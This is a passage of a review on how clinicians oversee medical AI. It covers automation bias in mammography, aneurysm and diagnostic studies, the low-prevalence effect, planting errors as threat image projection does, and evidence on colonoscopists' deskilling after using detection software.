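These radiologists missed more cancers but became better at telling women with cancer from women without it. The researchers think that reading a set of images with so many cancers had made the radiologists unusually ready to recall women, and that the software, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, moved them back toward its own threshold for recall. The radiologists wrongly dropped a suspicion more often when it was based on a subtle sign, such as a distortion in the tissue, than on specks of calcium.

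Bernstein and colleagues summarize an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which one group read mammograms with computer-aided detection and another read them without it. Of the cancers that the computer had failed to mark, the aided group recognized 21% and the unaided group 46%. A shift between rounds can't explain this difference, because the experiment compared separate groups. The absence of a mark therefore probably does lead readers to miss cancers, even if 32 points overstates the effect.

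Directing attention is also how such software helps. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists read mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. RSNA (2025) reports that with the software they detected cancer more accurately and focused more on suspicious areas. A reader who looks harder at the marked areas has less attention for the rest of the image, which matters only when the cancer is in an unmarked area.

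### False alarms and the cost of disagreeing

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they used the software for only some of the scans, so a general change between sessions can't account for the results. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

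Only the three least experienced readers, residents with at most a year in neuroradiology, were clearly swayed by the false alarms. They rated the vessel in question as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 with it, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Three board-certified radiologists gave the "certainly free" rating 18 times without the software and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave it 19 times either way.

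Experience seems to have protected these specialists better than it did the most experienced group in the mammography experiment. One reason may be that each mark pointed to a particular spot they could check. The false alarms were normal structures, such as loops in a blood vessel, that a specialist has seen many times. Specialists may also expect false alarms. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine positive results from a typical system would be correct.

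The residents also benefited the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. The experiment included no aneurysms that the software had missed, so it can't show whether the residents would have missed those too. Many of the readers assumed the product was built to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might overlook.

Two of the radiologists said that in practice they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. In these cases the decision follows the software even though the radiologist's own judgment may be sound.

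Bernstein and colleagues tested the effect of part of this pressure. In one session they told radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. The radiologists ordered needless scans after 86.0% of false alarms when they thought the result would be kept, and 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted. The difference is small, but nobody could sue over an experimental reading, so the pressure could be greater in a real hospital.

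### Physicians trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources.

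Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received the altered advice named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These figures cover all six cases, but the advice was altered in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the altered cases was about 29 points. Scores for overall diagnostic reasoning were also lower with the altered advice, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%.

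The course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. It may still have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. There was also no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap is probably due to good advice improving performance, as in the mammography experiment.

Physicians don't accept everything a language model tells them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without, although the model scored 92% alone. The trial did not establish why, but some physicians may have prompted the model badly, and others may have rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. A physician who can't tell good advice from bad may reject a correct suggestion as well as follow a wrong one.

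### Net benefit in the MASAI trial

The experiments exposed clinicians to far more AI errors than they would see at work. Twelve of the 90 X-rays came with a wrong result, as did half of the cases in the AI-training trial. To judge whether an AI helps on balance, researchers need to measure patient outcomes when its errors occur at their usual rate.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial. AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also provided decision support. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

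Radiologists with the AI software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and did 44% less reading work. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screening rounds with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had overlooked many additional cancers because the software didn't mark them.

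This result is consistent with the experiments. Suppose the software marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. If readers catch 39% of those 15 instead of 71%, as in the eye-tracking experiment, they miss about five more cancers. They still find more cancers overall if the marks help them find more than five extra among the other 85. Patients as a group are then better off, even though the readers have become a weaker check on the software.

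MASAI can't show how often this happened, because it tested the sorting of images and the decision support together and did not measure separately how radiologists responded to wrong verdicts. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional tumors found would never have caused harm.

The balance can be less favorable with other systems. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

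### A lapse or a lost skill

None of these results is evidence of deskilling. In the mammography experiment, the 12 wrong suggestions and the 28 right ones came in the same set of 40 images. The advice changed from one image to the next, but a radiologist's skill can't disappear and return that quickly. RSNA reports that the radiologists read faster as the experiment went on, but they may have been getting used to the screen.

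The eye-tracking experiment measured the readers' unaided performance only before they used the software. The researchers would have needed a third round, with the AI switched off again, to look for a lasting effect. Even that might have shown little, because the readers had limited experience with AI and 60 mammograms are few compared with months of routine use. The colonoscopy studies come closer to testing for a lasting effect, because they measure how well doctors perform without AI after using it regularly.

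If radiologists can still read a mammogram but follow a wrong suggestion from the software, a hospital could help the same day by changing when or how the software shows its suggestions. Radiologists who had lost the skill would need practice before any change to the screen could help them catch the software's errors again.

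## Why rare errors are hard to notice, and planting errors as a remedy

The clinicians in these experiments saw a wrong AI verdict every few cases. At work they might see hundreds of correct verdicts before a wrong one, and people get worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer. An accurate AI could therefore weaken oversight because its errors are rare.

### Rare targets

Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people say whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence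 effect with probe trials* that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

*The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined much rarer targets, using millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Cancers missed by screening software could be about that rare. In the MASAI trial, about eight women in 1,000 had cancer, so software that missed 15% of cancers would miss one in about 0.12% of mammograms. The comparison is loose because radiologists are trained and look for every cancer, not only those the software leaves unmarked.

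When targets are rare, people may miss them because they stop searching sooner or demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Their minds also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of missed rare targets. Some misses are slips, which people catch if they get a chance to correct their last answer. Without feedback, however, people sometimes count more doubtful items as targets when clear ones become rare, instead of demanding stronger evidence.

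Signal detection theory shows how much a higher bar for flagging errors can matter by itself. If a share r of the AI's verdicts are wrong, an overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag a verdict only when the evidence in that case favors an error by more than (1 − r)/r to 1. The table shows the results for an overseer whose ability to tell wrong verdicts from correct ones is the same in every row (d′ = 2.0).

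| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Evidence needed to flag one | Wrong verdicts caught | Right verdicts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 10% | 0.05% |

This overseer catches 84% of errors when they are common and 10% when they are rare, without any loss of skill or attention.

Real radiologists show a similar shift. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, where half the women had cancer, radiologists working without AI caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, other radiologists had caught only 61% of the same cancers but cleared 98% of the healthy women. The researchers did not tell the study's radiologists how common cancer was, but think they gradually noticed. A lower bar for flagging cancer may not explain the whole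 difference, since the radiologists in ordinary screening also had information such as biopsy history.

### Watching a machine

In the classic experiments on monitoring automation, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected most faults. The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and participants had to catch any the computer missed. If they missed one too, the gauge returned to normal on its own after ten seconds.

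For one group, the computer corrected a constant share of the faults, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the other, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group with varying reliability did better in all the later ones. After 40 minutes, that group caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the same contrast with 40 participants. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, and people then caught the failures very efficiently.

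These experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of rarity. In the 1992 experiment, participants whose computer corrected 14 faults out of 16 did not do significantly worse than those whose computer corrected 9. People seem to have relaxed because the machine was consistent rather than because it was accurate. But the groups were small, and even the better computer missed one fault in eight, so the result is weak evidence about how people would oversee a machine that misses one in a hundred.

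*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came right after a visible failure, compared with only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a failure makes people alert only briefly. Participants often felt confident after missing a defect, and seeing how earlier rounds had turned out did not correct this.

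A general warning may make people slightly more likely to notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. But those who noticed errors thought that more than a fifth of the recommendations were wrong, so the study did not test rare errors.

### Is checking less a mistake?

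Checking less as errors become rarer can be a sensible use of attention. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, an overseer spends 80 minutes checking for each error caught. If it is wrong in 1%, the overseer spends almost seven hours. A busy radiologist might help patients more by spending that time on something else. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* describes Wolfe's view that giving up early on rare things is adaptive in the natural world, though harmful in screening. The participants in the 1992 experiment also had good reason to neglect the gauges, because the researchers had told them to focus on the other two tasks.

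Other results from that experiment, however, are hard to explain as good use of attention. The group whose automation varied in reliability caught more faults than the group whose automation's reliability stayed constant, and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The constant group could apparently have checked more without doing worse at its other tasks. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

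People also have poor information for deciding how much to check, because they judge the AI's error rate by the errors they notice. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and an overseer catches half of its errors, the AI will seem to be wrong only 1% of the time. The overseer then has reason to check less, and checking less makes the AI seem even more accurate because fewer errors are caught.

The right amount of checking also depends on how much harm an error does. If missing an error is 99 times as bad as flagging a correct verdict, the evidence needed in the table's last row falls from 99:1 to 1:1. The overseer then catches about eight of the ten errors in 1,000 cases, but also flags 157 correct verdicts. A hospital may want that trade-off for cancer but not for a minor finding. It is reasonable to check a better AI less, but an overseer's own sense of how rare errors have become is a poor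 guide to how much less.

### Errors that no single case reveals

Some failures stay hidden no matter how carefully a person examines each case. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Sánchez gives its area under the curve as 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect model 100%.

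A doctor can't tell from a few patients whether a model's risk estimates are accurate. Suppose a model gives each of 20 patients a 20% risk of sepsis. On average, four of them will develop it if the model is right, and two if the true risk is 10%. But even if the model is right, chance will produce two cases or fewer about one time in five. The doctor would need recorded outcomes for roughly a hundred such patients to tell the two possibilities apart with much confidence.

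The Epic model was inaccurate, so its history is not evidence that accurate AI makes people less attentive. It shows only that someone has to pool the cases to find errors, as weather services do when they verify forecasts. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight.

### Threat image projection

When people could spot an error in an individual case but overlook it because such errors are rare, an organization can plant more of them. Many airports already do something similar with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system. While screeners work, software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat to some X-rays of passengers' bags. The screeners don't know which X-rays contain a planted item, so they must decide about each bag as usual. A screener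 who reports a planted item learns immediately that it wasn't real.

The software records these responses and calculates the share of planted items each screener finds. Published averages range from about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

There is little public evidence on whether the system improves detection of real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not, and found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

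In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped.

Becker and colleagues mixed planted targets with ordinary ones. In the last of their four experiments, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. There were 150 ordinary images, 30 of which contained a target. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 planted images that all contained a target. The students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets when the planted images were added and 68.7% when they were not. Planting helped even without feedback, apparently because it made targets seem more common. Feedback may have made it more effective.

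In an earlier experiment where every planted target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's gaze toward similar shapes. Planting targets therefore seems to teach people what to look for more than it makes them generally vigilant.

### The costs of planting

Planted errors may lead overseers to reject more of the AI's correct verdicts. In Wolfe's study, bursts of targets increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, but their students only had to tell a T from an L, which is so easy that they made almost no false alarms to begin with.

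The earlier table gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a hospital would have to add about 100 planted errors to every 1,000 real cases to raise the apparent error rate to 10%. Suppose that, apart from the extra work, the only effect is that the overseer flags verdicts on weaker evidence, as suits a 10% error rate. Among the real cases, the overseer would catch between four and five of the ten errors instead of one, and flag about 18 right verdicts instead of fewer than one. That is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about five times the harm of a needless flag. The trade-off would be better if planting errors also made the overseer search more effectively, as the eye-tracking results suggest.

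Screeners can also learn to recognize planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who looks for these oddities could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

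Planted errors may be harder to make realistic when they have to imitate an AI's mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training on human feedback favors work that looks correct to human judges. The paper is about AI-generated research, where a mistake can be hard to spot in a long argument. This is less of a problem with a wrong mammogram category, but an error that a person invents may still differ from those the software makes.

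### Planting errors in AI verdicts

Planting an error is technically easy, because a hospital could replace "suspicious" with "benign" without inventing any reasons. But if it changed verdicts at random, many of the errors would be in obvious cases, and radiologists would seem better at catching errors than they are.

The hospital would do better to collect mammograms that its current software has misread and have experts confirm that the cancer was visible. It could then remove old dates and other clues and present the mammograms as new examinations. The system would have to reveal each planted case as soon as the radiologist decided, before the decision could reach a patient's record. The hospital should also track how often radiologists reject the software's correct verdicts, because a radiologist who rejected every verdict would catch every planted error.

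Finding enough errors to plant would be difficult. A program that screens 100,000 women a year with software that misses 1.2 cancers per 1,000 would collect at most 120 suitable cases a year. Planting 100 errors per 1,000 examinations would require 10,000 planted errors a year, so each case would have to appear about 80 times, and radiologists might start to recognize them. A hospital could plant far fewer if it only wanted to measure performance. With 50 planted errors, it could estimate the share that one radiologist catches to within about 14 percentage points.

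After each software update, the hospital would need to check whether its collection still resembled the software's mistakes. The collection would also contain only errors that someone had already found. Becker's students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted ones, so planted errors would probably not prepare radiologists for a new kind of error.

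## Whether unaided skill falls after working with AI

Planting errors may keep overseers alert, but it does little for people who can no longer recognize one. The most direct evidence on whether working with AI causes this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. A Polish study found a clear fall in unaided detection, while a Norwegian trial found almost none.

### A box on the screen

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the colon, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, or growths on the lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* describes how computer-aided detection software analyzes the video in real time and marks suspected polyps. A box appears on the screen, sometimes with a sound, but the software doesn't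 explain what looked suspicious.

When the software draws a box around a possible polyp, a doctor can check it by looking more closely at that spot, but the doctor needs unaided skill to find the polyps the software misses. The software also can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold unless the doctor brings it into view.

The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. The rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas found, since nobody knows how many a patient had. It can fall because doctors search less well or because fewer of their patients have adenomas. It also counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with five large ones.

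### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centers introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial, in which it was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

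The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before they started using the software and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for differences between patients, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centers.

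The doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (those that are large or look closer to cancer under a microscope) per colonoscopy in both periods, and cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a change in how often the doctors missed serious growths.

A few doctors account for much of the fall. The adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the women. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would help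 explain why rates fell more at some centers than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the overall rate.

The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this increase may have left doctors tired or short of time. But the centers also stopped doing the program's colonoscopies, so their total workload may not have risen much.

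A change in patients seems a more serious problem. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become much more common with age. More of them were men, which should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou also says it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to unaided colonoscopy. Sánchez adds that the rate may have changed with the season or as part of a longer trend.

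The results from days with the software on don't show whether unaided skill fell. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, down from 28.4% without any help a few months earlier. In a trial of the same software, detection rose by about a fifth, which would have taken the doctors to about 34%. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain the low rates both with and without the software. But so would a loss of skill, if the software gave its usual help to doctors who had become worse at searching. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of doctors who worked through the same winter without ever using the software.

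### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

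The Norwegian researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye, using an instrument in the image as a guide. In the table, the last two Polish figures come from the same three months, when the software was on for some days and off for others.

| Doctors | What counts as a detection | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
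|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did not measurably improve with the software and did only slightly worse after its removal. Between the first phase and the last, the rate fell for three of them and rose for three. The odds ratio for the group was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so the true rate could have fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%.

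The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software but seem to have kept little of that gain afterwards. Their rate as a group was higher in the last phase than in the first, mostly because of a change in who did the work. Three of the seven, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. If every inexperienced doctor had kept their first-phase rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of the last 476 patients, and they found them in 173. A statistical model that allows for differences between the doctors gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34), or almost no change.

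That model does not adjust for differences between patients. The median age of the inexperienced doctors' patients was 56 in the first phase and 61 in the last, and the odds of finding a polyp rose by about a fifth with every five years of age. Fewer patients in the last phase had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with lower detection. If the patients had been similar in both phases, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate might have fallen slightly.

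Because the phases ran in a fixed order, changes over time could also have affected the results. The inexperienced doctors' last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss caused by the software. Detection could also have fallen without the software. *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, a study of 1,769 procedures at one center, found that trainees detected fewer adenomas as they gained experience, perhaps because they began to inspect the colon less carefully. The result for the experienced doctors is more reliable, because they had less left to learn and their patients differed less between phases.

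### Do the results conflict?

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the odds ratio is 0.70 for the Polish doctors and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians. If the software had the same true effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. So the results are compatible with a modest loss of skill in both countries, but also with a loss in Poland and none in Norway.

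The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before, but found about as many advanced adenomas. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it would not have detected a change if doctors who are used to the software mainly overlook tiny growths. Missing tiny growths would also matter less to patients.

The Polish doctors alternated between aided and unaided days, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using the software. On an unaided day, a Polish doctor might still half expect the software's box to appear, whereas a Norwegian doctor in the last phase would have had time to return to old habits.

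A Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that had installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms. It analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, performed by 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without the software did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the others.

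However, ordinary learning over the three years could have masked a loss of skill, and the study covered only one hospital. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favorable editorial on the results, points out that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

A stable detection rate can also hide changes in what doctors find. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found larger adenomas more often without the software, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But distraction seems unlikely to have made doctors miss half of all cancers. The researchers matched patients instead of assigning them at random, so those examined without the software may have been sicker.

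*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) reviewed research published up to August 2026 and called the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

### Lost ability or less effort

Even if the fall in detection in Poland was real, the doctors may still have been able to find polyps as well as ever. Osmani questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study included 734 procedures with the software, about 39 per doctor. In the same months, each doctor did about 34 without it, so they were still practicing regularly.

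The doctors may instead have searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. The Hospitalist quotes them as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior."

Small changes in effort can affect detection. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* reports that, across 31,780 colonoscopies, doctors who took longer to withdraw the camera found more adenomas. Removing polyps lengthens withdrawal, so the researchers separately measured withdrawal times in colonoscopies where the doctor found nothing. Among 107 doctors, those with longer times in these colonoscopies still tended to have higher detection rates. A Polish doctor who started spending a minute less withdrawing the camera might therefore have found fewer adenomas without losing any ability. Budzyń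 and colleagues could not check whether this happened because they had no withdrawal times.

Experiments outside medicine show how quickly effort can fall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on fractions or reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. Half or slightly more of the participants had access to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which could give them the answers immediately. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem.

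| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems, and about half of the gap came from skipping more of them. In the first experiment, their solve rate was 16 points lower, their skip rate was nine points higher, and wrong answers made up the other seven points. In the second, the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

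The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but someone with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI became available, and the gap was six points, compared with 16 in the first.

People don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so these results can't be evidence of lost ability. Some of the extra wrong answers may reflect low effort, and others a lack of practice, because the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems by themselves. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those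 who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make people expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder. Something similar could happen to a doctor who gets used to seeing the AI's boxes appear. But the participants received the same pay whether or not they solved anything, while a doctor who gives up early puts a patient at risk. The experiments show that effort can fall quickly after AI help, but not how far it would fall in a hospital.

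Doctors may find fewer polyps after working with AI because they have lost ability or because they are making less effort. The harm to patients is the same, but the remedies differ. Doctors who have lost ability would inspect the colon for as long as before but miss more polyps, and they would need practice. Doctors who are making less effort would inspect it faster, and might improve within days if the hospital timed their inspections. A hospital could also test for lost ability by asking doctors to find polyps in recorded videos and rewarding accuracy. Those who did as well as before they had the software would still have the ability, even if they found fewer polyps in ordinary work.

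### Scheduled work without AI

Not every lost skill is worth preserving. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. A hospital could let doctors' unaided detection skills decline if the software became so good that nobody had to check it. But as long as a hospital expects doctors to find what the software misses, they need to be able to search without it.

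Several doctors have proposed regular work without AI to preserve this ability. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to track performance separately with and without AI. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, make a similar proposal for trainees, according to *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They compare it to the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots regularly switch off the autopilot and fly by hand.

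Evidence from aviation is stronger on whether automation weakens skills than on how to remedy it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. If pilots who rarely fly by hand do it worse, more practice will probably help. But this doesn't establish how many hours of practice pilots need, let alone doctors, whose work is different.

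The Polish study is a rough test of scheduled unaided work. After the software arrived, the doctors did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, probably far more than a hospital would set aside for practice. If their skill or effort fell, this unaided work did not prevent it, and if neither fell, there was no decline to prevent. The study therefore gives hospitals no reason to think that switching the software off is enough to prevent a decline.

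Unaided work might help more if doctors found out what they had missed. A doctor who overlooks a polyp while working without AI usually never learns of it. A hospital could record the procedure, run the software on the video afterwards and show the doctor any polyps it would have marked. This would reveal careless searching and give doctors a reason to keep looking closely. It would not teach them to find the polyps that the software misses, which is the skill an overseer needs most.

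To learn to make up for the software's weaknesses, doctors would need practice on cases in which it had failed. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees, together with special training on serrated lesions, which are polyps that are often flat and pale. The Polish researchers did not count most of these lesions, so their study can't show whether doctors became worse at finding them. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors with reliable software may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on bringing every part of the colon's lining into view. These doctors could find fewer polyps when the software is off but still compensate well for its weaknesses when it is on.

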